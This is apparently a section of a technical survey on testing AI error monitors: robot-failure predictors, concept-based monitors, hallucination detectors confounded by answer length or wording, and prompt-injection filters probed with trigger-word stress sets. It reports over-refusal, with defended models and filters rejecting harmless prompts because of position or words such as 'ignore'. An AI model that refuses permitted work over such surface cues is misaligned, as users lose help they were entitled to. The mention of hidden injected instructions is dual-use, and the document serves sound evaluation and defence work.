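At the lowest threshold, most failures get an early warning, but so do most successes. Before the point of no return, the AUROC was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.79. The policy's success rate varied from 12% on a task with two moka pots to 80% on a task with a book. Calculated from the success rates on the ten tasks, a rule that used only which task was running would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 attempts. The early signal may therefore contain nothing about how a particular attempt is going. Comparing failures with successes at the same task would help show whether it does.

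Some evidence comes from one task, in which a robot had to lift a pot. Ahmed and colleagues tested monitors on the opening frames of attempts, but most failures happened only after the robot had grasped the pot. The AUROC was 0.60 with raw activations and 0.58 with named features, so the opening frames were little help in predicting the outcome. On another task, the robot had to press a bell, and the arm stopped short of it in every failure. Named features reached an AUROC of 0.72 on that task.

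A high AUROC within failed attempts can also be misleading. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe that distinguished the steps before a failure from other steps of the same failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.972. But in normal conditions, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. If the steps before failure tend to come late in an attempt, a probe could achieve a high AUROC partly by tracking elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a clock that raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The clock's median delay after the start of a failure was 49 to 158 steps, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features.

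### Monitors built to be readable

Other researchers build named concepts into the monitor itself. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, used a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores named concepts and then chooses a class from those scores alone. When an object detector reports a person or a car, the monitor checks that region of the image for five parts of a person, such as a head or a leg, and five parts of a car, such as a wheel or a door. It raises an alarm if the class it chooses differs from the detector's. A reviewer can then see that the monitor rejected a "person" because it found no head, arms or legs.

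Naming the concepts did not make the monitor robust. The plain version recognised 89% of people on clean images but only 33% to 35% under fog, blur, snow and other corruptions. A filter that removes colour information raised this to 65% to 86%. Even with the filter, the monitor caught only 4% of the people and 12% of the cars that a detector reported where the labels showed none. The researchers inspected more than 50 of the detections it missed and found that most were due to faults in the labels.

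Fine-tuning on another detector's mistakes raised recall from 1% to 95% for pedestrians and from 7% to 56% for cars. But the labels recorded only whether a detection was wrong, so nothing in them kept the output named "wheel" tied to wheels. Keser and colleagues did not report how accurate the concepts were afterwards. Developers can make a monitor less readable as they improve it.

Several later monitors also use concepts. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, rank concepts by how strongly an image activates them to decide whether a classifier's answer is reliable, and report fewer false positives than earlier methods. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) describes a detector that checks traffic signs against rules about their concepts, so a reviewer can trace a higher score to the rules an image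 breaks. Rules found by search depend on which unfamiliar images the search uses. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025), rejecting images by their concepts alone worked better than rejecting them by uncertainty at medium rejection rates, but worse at high ones.

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that pushes an image's activations towards the concepts typical of its predicted class and rejects the image if the score for that class changes too much. A clinician who didn't know the labels recognised shared medical features in the images that activated each concept. The detector beat twelve others on retinal scans and tissue images. On endoscopy images, with far fewer training examples, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for an older distance-based method. Because the detector adds 20 concepts together before pushing the activations,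 the score doesn't show which concept caused a rejection.

The simplest readable monitor is a weighted sum of measurements. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (Runtas and Petković, 2024) compares one such monitor, a logistic regression, with a small neural network. Both filter out false reports of unknown objects on the road, using 75 measurements of each report, such as its size, position and uncertainty. The neural network had an AUROC of 0.968, and the logistic regression had 0.934.

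To see whether the logistic regression and the neural network rely on similar information, Runtas and Petković ranked the measurements by their importance to the logistic regression. They then retrained both monitors repeatedly, adding one measurement at a time in that order. Neither improved much after about 21. Runtas and Petković conclude that the same measurements matter most to both, so replacing the logistic regression with the neural network may sacrifice little interpretability. But the ranking came from the logistic regression, and a different set of 21 might have served the neural network just as well. Even if both rely on the same measurements, the network can combine them in ways that the ranking doesn't show. Retraining the network without the top 21 would be a stronger test.

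### When the name fits but the monitor uses something else

The main objection to all these methods is that a plausible name may not describe what drives the monitor's score. Ahmed and colleagues partly answer it. Their feature names hold on new episodes, and in the weighted-sum version we know exactly how much each feature contributes. That is much stronger evidence than a label someone chose after looking at a few examples. But because of three details of MIND, a feature's name may still not match the information the monitor gets from it.

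Many features can share one name. For π0.5 in simulation, the monitor received 4,425 features with only 31 names between them, an average of more than 140 per name. Two features named "bowl is grasped" might be active in different scenes, and the monitor can weight them differently. Adding up their contributions under one name would hide any cue that depends on which of the two is active.

The naming rule and the monitor also differ in which activity they consider. The naming rule can test a feature only at particular positions in the network's input and only where it is strongly active, above a threshold that can be as high as 30% of its maximum, while the monitor counts any activity at any position. Ahmed and colleagues note that weak activity tends to occur in many kinds of frames, so a name that is 90% precise for strong activity may be wrong much of the time for weak activity.

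Finally, the minimum recall is low, so a feature can keep the name "bowl is grasped" even if it is off in 95% of the frames in which the robot holds the bowl. Other features with the same name may be active in some of those frames, but an inactive feature is still weaker evidence than an active one. When an explanation concludes that the policy never represented the bowl as grasped, the features may have missed that representation.

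Rogers and colleagues give an example of a name that failed to predict when its feature was active. They looked for features whose strongest activity came in failed attempts and had a model describe video clips of the robot. It described one feature as "open gripper approaching the not-yet-grasped middle moka pot". A second model then used only that description to predict which new clips would activate the feature. Its AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. The average over all 12 descriptions was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features, so the method worked better than chance overall. The researchers treat the individual descriptions as hypotheses.

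Even the link between that feature and failure is doubtful. Of the 30 attempts in which it was most active, 29 failed, but all 30 were at the moka pot task, which the policy fails 88% of the time. A feature that marked only the task would therefore show about 26 failures in 30 attempts. Picking the most extreme of 2,048 features could explain much of the difference between 26 and 29.

Testing names on more episodes doesn't help if two properties always occur together, as in the earlier example of grain and the portable scanner. Both names would have the same precision and recall, so the choice between them would depend on which one the researchers had listed.

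## Comparing the monitor with signals that cannot see the error

Even when developers can't tell which cue a scan monitor uses, they can compare it with a control baseline, a simple predictor that lacks the information the monitor is supposed to use. Here, the baseline never examines the scan. If it does as well as the monitor on the same cases, the test gives no evidence that the monitor uses the scan.

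For the invented scan monitor, a suitable baseline receives only the name of the scanner and scores every portable scan higher than every fixed one. The test set has 90,000 pairs of an error and a correct case. In 45,600 of them, the error comes from the portable scanner and the correct case from a fixed one, so the baseline ranks them correctly. In another 38,800, both scans come from the same type of scanner, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The baseline's AUROC is therefore (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000, or 0.72. If the monitor's AUROC is 0.70, as in the earlier example, the scanner's name predicts errors slightly better than a monitor that examines the whole image.

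### Random labels for probes

An early version of this idea addressed the worry that a probe may learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

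| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags. But the large network can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A weighted sum was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

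Later work criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is trivial and unlike real language, because the best predictor of random tags is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Random labels are still a standard control, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them.

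Random labels have a more basic limitation for error monitors. They show how much a probe can memorise, but a spurious signal such as answer length is a real pattern in the real labels, so a highly selective probe could still rely on it.

Shuffling the real labels within groups is a better test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from hidden states taken at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its individual state. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average gain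 in AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

The same control would expose the scan monitor's reliance on scanner type. Shuffling the error labels separately among portable and fixed scans leaves only the two error rates, 30% and 5%, to learn. A monitor that detects only the scanner type would therefore do equally well with real and shuffled labels.

### Word overlap against 22 hallucination detectors

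In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used a control baseline to test 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets, with 12 language models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, but only a few methods and two of the datasets on the other 11 models.

Four of the datasets put the answer text in the prompt. The base model reads a correct and a false answer instead of generating its own, while the detector examines the model's activations. Any difference in wording between the two answers can affect those activations. In one of these datasets, *HaluEval* (2023), an automatic two-step process generated 30,000 false answers, dialogue replies and summaries, so a detector might learn to recognise the style of that process.

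The baseline measures word overlap:

score = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts and gives more weight to rare words. The cosine between two such lists is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words. If all words have equal weight, two answers that each contain four different words and share two of them have a cosine of 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's on the same dataset. They chose 0.05 because it exceeds the typical margin of error of their scores, about 0.024.

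This baseline has no access to the model, but it has the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. The formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, but an AUROC requires a score for each answer.

The table compares word overlap with two trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The older probe, SAPLMA, uses the activations of a single layer. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the changes in activations between four of the upper layers.

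| Dataset | Word overlap | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench (mixed topics) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on documents) | not given | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Word overlap alone identifies the false answers in HaluEval almost perfectly, so DRIFT's AUROC of 0.96 there is no evidence that it detects anything inside the model. When the researchers had the model write its own answers, the AUROC fell to 0.62. They attribute the drop to the missing answer text. That is probably the main reason, but a model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than false answers written for a benchmark.

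HaluBench and RAGTruth are supposed to avoid the problem because the model answers freely. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached about 0.91, and each averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. But their results table also includes a 0.39 and a 0.78, the latter from a probe based on how much the activations vary when the model answers the same question repeatedly. If the 0.78 is correct, detectors can do better on RAGTruth than they conclude.

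They also describe word overlap as at chance, about 0.50, when the model answers freely, but their table gives it 0.77 on HaluBench and no value on RAGTruth. Their reported lead of 0.144 for DRIFT on HaluBench also implies a baseline of 0.77. The two probes therefore beat word overlap by about 0.14, not 0.41, which is still well above the 0.05 margin.

The models also probably did not write their own answers on HaluBench. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes each HaluBench entry as a passage, a question, an answer and a label of PASS or FAIL. If the tests used those ready-made answers, the probes recognised false answers that the base model read. That would be useful for checking documents, but it wouldn't show that a model's activations reveal its own errors.

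The flags don't always follow the stated rule either. On HaluEval, DRIFT is only 0.02 below the baseline but has no flag, while on MedHallu another method is flagged despite beating the baseline by 0.29. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT leads by 0.04, so the rule would flag it, yet the researchers count this result as a real internal signal. DRIFT's own score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The central warning about HaluEval still holds, because a score computed without access to the model nearly solves the dataset. The list of detectors that passed the test is less reliable.

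### What the question alone predicts

A detector can learn which kinds of question a model usually gets wrong, even without answer text in the prompt. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) studied probes that read a model's activations at the point where its answer begins and predict whether the answer will be correct. These activations contain information about the question, such as its topic, and possibly about the model, such as whether it knows the fact.

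Yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. Llama-3-8B answered 73% of those in the Mintaka dataset correctly, but only 40% of the numerical ones. Other questions have faulty answer keys. In the ParaRel dataset, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can therefore do well by predicting an error whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

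To estimate how much the question alone predicts, Seo and colleagues took these steps:

1. Have the base model answer the questions, and record which answers are right.
2. Convert each question into a list of numbers with sBERT, a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the base model was right. Its AUROC is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE.
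4. Train a classifier of the same design on the base model's activations, and subtract the AQE from its AUROC.

The small model has no access to the base model's activations and presumably knows few of the facts. Whatever it predicts should therefore come from the question. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset | Question alone (AQE) | Activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
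| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(For HotpotQA and Mintaka, the published differences are 0.122 and 0.085, which don't match the AUROCs reported for those datasets.)

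On ParaRel, a classifier given only the question, with no information about the base model, reached an AUROC of 0.826, so a score above 0.8 on this dataset is not evidence that a model has information about its own knowledge. When the test questions came from new topics, the question-only classifier performed much worse, and the full probe also lost much of its accuracy.

The subtraction assumes that the contributions of the question and the model add up, which can be tested with the ParaRel results. The question alone gives an AUROC of 0.826, which is 0.326 above random guessing (0.5). The base model's confidence in the first word of its answer, which Seo and colleagues treat as mostly information about the model, gives 0.710, or 0.210 above guessing. If the two contributions added up, using both would give 0.5 + 0.326 + 0.210 = 1.036, above the maximum of 1. A probe with both the activations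 and the confidence reached 0.888.

The two signals must therefore overlap, and the subtraction counts the whole overlap toward the question. Confidence alone improves on guessing by 0.210, but the activations add only 0.062 to what the question already predicts. A Shapley value, which averages over both orders, would be about 0.136 if confidence stands in for the information about the model. Seo and colleagues describe their measure as a special case of Shapley analysis, but it uses only the order in which the question comes first. Confidence is an imperfect stand-in because its AUROC fell to 0.595 on new topics, which suggests that it partly reflected the topic. The published difference is still a useful measure of what the activations add to the question, but it doesn't measure all the information they hold about the model's knowledge.

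The estimate also depends on how much information about the question sBERT captures. On Explain, which asks for a description of a person, place or work, moving to new topics lowered the full probe's AUROC by 0.161 and the question-only classifier's by 0.075. The activations may have contained information about the topics that sBERT missed. If so, some of the original difference of 0.153 came from the question but was attributed to the model.

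Predicting errors from the question alone can still be useful. If a base model really is bad at history, the topic is a predictive and perhaps stable signal, but it doesn't distinguish the model's wrong history answers from its right ones.

### Labels that penalise long answers

Control baselines can't reveal a detector's true performance if the labels are wrong. Many hallucination benchmarks label answers automatically by comparing them with a reference. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If this series has k words, the answer has n and the reference has m, the score is

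ROUGE-L = 2k / (n + m).

Researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The model's answer gives the same year but also names the author, and is 12 words long. It scores 2/13, or 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six words or more scores below 0.3.

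The scoring method can greatly change the labels. When Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, without seeing any examples first, ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of its answers correct, while a language model acting as judge accepted 39.0%.

An example shows how far such labels can distort a test. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 wrong, and half of each group are long. Length then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labeller marks every long answer wrong but labels the short ones correctly. The answers labelled wrong include 50 long and 25 short ones, while all 25 answers labelled right are short. The AUROC of length rises to 50/75 + ½ × 25/75 = 0.83, although length is still unrelated to whether an answer is right.

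Santilli, Goliński and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). If labelling mistakes are independent of a detector's score, they may pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any detector. If the mistakes and the score both depend on something else, such as the answer's length, the mistakes can make the detector look better or worse than it is. Many detectors' scores depend on length. One detector uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If each has a probability of 0.9, an answer with five has a probability of 0.59 and an answer with twenty has a probability of 0.12, so the longer answer seems much less certain.

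The results for Mistral-7B in *The Illusion of Progress* show how much the choice of labels matters. These are average AUROCs over three question-answering datasets:

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore (how much activations vary across answers) | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy (how much answers differ in meaning) | 0.782 | 0.712 |
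| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length beats all three detectors. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is clearly better than length, and Eigenscore barely is. Eigenscore also had a correlation of 0.89 with length on Mistral-7B and 0.83 on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may owe much of its apparent success to length. (The drop of "up to 45.9%" for perplexity in the abstract is from 0.852 to 0.584 on NQ-Open. Measured from the original score, as usual, this is a drop of 31%.)

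In another test, the researchers lengthened the model's answers by repeating sentences, without changing the content. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. This rise cannot reflect better recognition of false statements, because the statements were the same.

The judge's labels are probably much better than ROUGE-L's, but a comparison with human ratings in *The Illusion of Progress* exaggerates the gap. The researchers chose 200 answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L had to be wrong whenever the judge was right. In a study of 450 answers, Santilli and colleagues also found that language-model judges agreed best with people, but they recommend checking a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task.

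The two studies differ on how useful length is when the labels are better. In the tests by Santilli and colleagues, length came last. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it remained competitive when the models were first given five example answers. For Mistral-7B, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore.

One possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than most short answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this setting, which is about 27% of the answers that counted as hallucinations. Mistral-7B refused only 117, so refusals can't explain much of its result. (Length needs controlling in deception data too, as "Whether deception probes respond to lying or to its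 surface signs" explains.)

### What it means to match a baseline

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but use different cues. Suppose a length baseline flags 50 of 100 false answers and none of 100 true ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A detector that flags only the other 50 false answers has the same AUROC, and together the two catch every false answer. A detector that flags the same 50 answers as the baseline also has the same AUROC but adds nothing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with about the same AUROC as word overlap is at best picking up information already present in the prompt's text, but this doesn't follow from the similar AUROCs.

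A match therefore shows only that the benchmark can't distinguish a detector of false answers from a detector of their wording or length. Monitors don't always use the shortcuts available to them. On HaluEval, word overlap reached 0.98, but SAPLMA, which could learn from the same data, reached only 0.54.

Developers can test whether a monitor adds information to a baseline by training one simple model on the baseline's score and another on both the baseline's and the monitor's scores, then comparing the two models on fresh cases. They can also measure the monitor's AUROC among answers of roughly the same length. If it drops to 0.5, the monitor provides no useful information beyond length on that test, but if it stays high, length can't fully explain the monitor's performance.

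Beating a baseline is also limited evidence, because the monitor may use a shortcut that the baseline does not capture. HaluBench includes questions about finance, medical research and sports, and errors may be more common in some of these fields than in others. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test a question-only classifier, so topic could explain some of the probes' 0.14 lead over word overlap.

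### When length is a useful warning

A simple baseline can also be worth using as a monitor. In *HalluCXR* (2026), Wang and Li tested six image-interpreting models on 856 chest X-rays. They gave each model three tasks per image: describe all findings, say whether a particular finding is present, and suggest possible diagnoses. This produced 15,408 outputs. An output counted as a hallucination if it reported a finding that wasn't in the reference labels or missed one that was.

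Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters, and the others 402. A model that used only length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the stated confidence, the type of task and the number of findings in the X-ray raised this to 0.858. Length by itself had an AUROC of 0.782 over all outputs. A model that uses only length should rank outputs in the same order as length does, so the 0.843 probably comes from a different selection of outputs.

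The link plausibly arises because a longer report makes more claims, and one false claim is enough to make the whole report count as a hallucination. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a report with ten claims has about a 65% chance of containing at least one error. This link would exist even with perfect labels, unlike the one created by ROUGE-L.

But much of the effect comes from the type of task. Requests for possible diagnoses produced long outputs, and for the five models that write free text, at least 96.5% of these counted as hallucinations. Some of these labels may be unfair, because a list of possible diagnoses naturally includes conditions the patient doesn't have. Questions about one particular finding produced short outputs with far fewer hallucinations. Within each task, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for possible diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and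 0.449 for questions about one finding. Length therefore helps somewhat to identify which outputs are hallucinated in the first two tasks, but is useless in the third.

Wang and Li suggest sending long outputs to a person for review. Their best threshold, 745 characters, catches 68.7% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10.7% of the other outputs. About 72% of all outputs contain a hallucination, so roughly 94% of the flagged outputs would contain one, as would 47% of the accepted ones. The rule is an easy way to decide which outputs to review first, but accepting the rest without review would be unsafe.

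How well the rule works also depends on the model. The shortest fifth of outputs had a hallucination rate of 59.1%, compared with 34.6% for the next fifth, because one model, BiomedCLIP, writes very short outputs that often miss findings. If a hospital limited every report to 700 characters, the rule would accept all of them, including those with errors.

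## Changing the suspected cue while the correct verdict stays fixed

Suppose a filter rejects many harmless emails that contain the word "ignore" and also have a commanding tone. To test whether the word itself triggers the rejections, developers can take harmless emails, add or remove the word, and run the filter on both versions.

### The two-by-two design

These filters guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The filter checks the text first and rejects it if it seems to contain an attack. The text alone determines whether a rejection is warranted, and an innocent use of "ignore" doesn't turn a harmless email into an attack.

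The test sorts cases by two questions: whether the text has the suspected cue, and whether rejection is warranted. These are the rejection rates of an invented filter:

| | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| With "ignore" | 95% | 23% |
| Without "ignore" | 55% | 3% |

In ordinary test data, most attacks contain the word and most harmless texts don't. If 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless texts contain it, the filter catches 91% of attacks and falsely rejects only 4% of harmless texts. Those figures hide its poor results on attacks without the word and harmless texts with it, because the data contain few of either. A stress test supplies more of the harmless texts: it is a set of cases that carry a suspected cue but should not be rejected. (Researchers also build stress tests for deception probes, as "Whether deception probes respond to lying or to its surface signs" describes.)

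The cue effect measures how much the cue changes the monitor's verdicts:

cue effect = rejection rate on harmless inputs with the cue − rejection rate on matched harmless inputs without it.

Here it is 23% − 3%, or 20 percentage points. The best match for an input is the same input without the cue. Suppose the harmless column comes from 200 emails, each in two versions. The filter rejects 42 of them only with the word, 2 only without it and 4 either way, so the cue effect is (42 − 2)/200. With b and c for the two kinds of changed verdict and n for the number of pairs, the standard error is

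√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(44 − 8) / 200 = 0.03.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 14 to 26 points. The filter's results on attacks are still needed, because a filter that never rejects anything has a cue effect of 0.

This test supports a causal claim because the two versions differ only in the edit, so the edit must have caused any consistent change in the verdict. Reading samples and comparing a monitor with control baselines can't support such a claim, because neither changes the input. But an edit can change more than the cue. Adding "ignore" also makes a sentence longer and perhaps clumsier, so a careful test also tries adding a neutral word to the same emails instead. If the neutral word raised the rejection rate from 3% to 5%, only 18 points of the 20-point increase would be due to "ignore" itself.

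When a monitor predicts a base model's errors, editing the input can change the correct verdict by changing whether the base model is right. To find out whether grain caused the rejections of portable scans in the earlier example, developers can add grain to clean scans from the fixed machines, run the classifier again and keep only the scans it gets right both with and without the grain. If the monitor rejects many more of these scans once they are grainy, it responds to grain. If the rejection rate stays the same, and the added grain resembles the grain in portable scans, the monitor must be rejecting portable scans for another reason.

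### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, the best-known stress test for injection filters, which consists of 339 harmless prompts. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand. A typical harmless use is asking whether you can ignore a warning in your code.

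ProtectAIv2, a widely used open filter, rejected 43% of these prompts, compared with 14% of ordinary harmless ones. Meta's PromptGuard rejected 99%, but it also rejected 73% of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of its failure. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, rejected just one NotInject prompt, but it detected only 28% of attacks.

Newer filters do much better on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report these false rejection rates by number of trigger words:

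| Filter | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Granite Guardian, the rates correspond to 2, 6 and 12 prompts out of 113. The steady rise suggests that the effects of trigger words add up, although the three groups contain different prompts and may differ in other ways. The zeros are harder to interpret because all eight are general safety filters, which look for harmful content rather than injected instructions in particular, and some rarely reject anything. At the usual threshold, two of the three versions of ShieldGemma also did poorly at identifying harmful content. LLaDA-Guard, the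 researchers' own filter, did well on both tests.

Lek and colleagues also ran a properly matched test with a different cue. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and an unsafe prompt, and asked the filters to judge only the response. Replacing the safe prompt with the unsafe one raised the share of responses rejected by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The effect was close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard had few false rejections on NotInject but a large cue effect here, which shows that a filter can resist one misleading cue and depend heavily on another.

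### Position, trigger words and topic

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for three shortcuts. They tested separate filters as well as StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a language model (train it further on new examples) to resist attacks, so that the model itself does the rejecting.

To test position, they put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused to answer each. On MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions, the refusal rates were:

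| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The first and second questions were different, but random selection should make them about equally hard on average. Swapping their order would match the difficulty exactly. Even so, a gap of 84 points for Llama 3 with StruQ, against 3.5 points without a defence, leaves little doubt that position matters. Attacks often come late in a prompt, after the legitimate request, so position probably predicts attacks in the training data, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from a harmless second question.

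For trigger words, Li and colleagues compared 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts with the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words. They then removed the trigger words from those 113 prompts and ran the filters again. Only this last step gives a matched cue effect:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts rejected | With three trigger words | Same prompts, words removed | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
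| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 30.1 points |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 10.8 points |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 9.8 points |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 8.0 points |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 0.9 points |

According to the abstract, inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. The closest figure in the results is LakeraGuard's gap of 49.4 points, but it compares different prompts, and the stress set has three trigger words per prompt. With the words removed, LakeraGuard still rejects 47.7% of the prompts, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the prompts' subject or style. Removing words can also break a sentence, which might itself cause rejections. The trigger words clearly matter for ProtectAIv2, but they make almost no difference for Deepset, because it rejects nearly everything anyway.

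The evidence for a topic shortcut is much weaker. Li and colleagues planned to compare topics that appeared in the defence's training data with topics that did not, but they don't report that comparison. They report that average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell by 9 to 19 points after fine-tuning. Five of the six averages behind this claim match the position test's results for first and second questions combined. On first questions alone, accuracy fell by about 3 to 7 points. Most of the supposed topic effect therefore seems to be the position effect, and accuracy can fall without any rejections.

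### Harmless prompts from outside sources

People or language models wrote most of these harmless prompts to test filters, and real users may write differently. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, therefore compared 600 harmless prompts written for the test with 872 from three public collections of prompts and conversations. They selected the outside prompts by topic, such as security or writing instructions for a model, without looking at how any filter classified them. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 prompts from the whole set and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

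Shire and Kim trained three filters themselves and tested four existing ones. These are the shares of harmless prompts they rejected:

| Filter | Outside prompts | Prompts written for the test |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the study | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-frequency model, trained for the study | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 8.3% | 41.0% |
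| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 23.7% | 9.7% |

On ordinary harmless prompts, the DeBERTa-v3 filter had a false rejection rate of only 1.2%. Relying on the written prompts would have exaggerated the problem almost fivefold for ProtectAI and understated it by more than half for Llama Guard. Neither column predicts how often false rejections would occur in actual use, because all the prompts concern topics close to those of real attacks.

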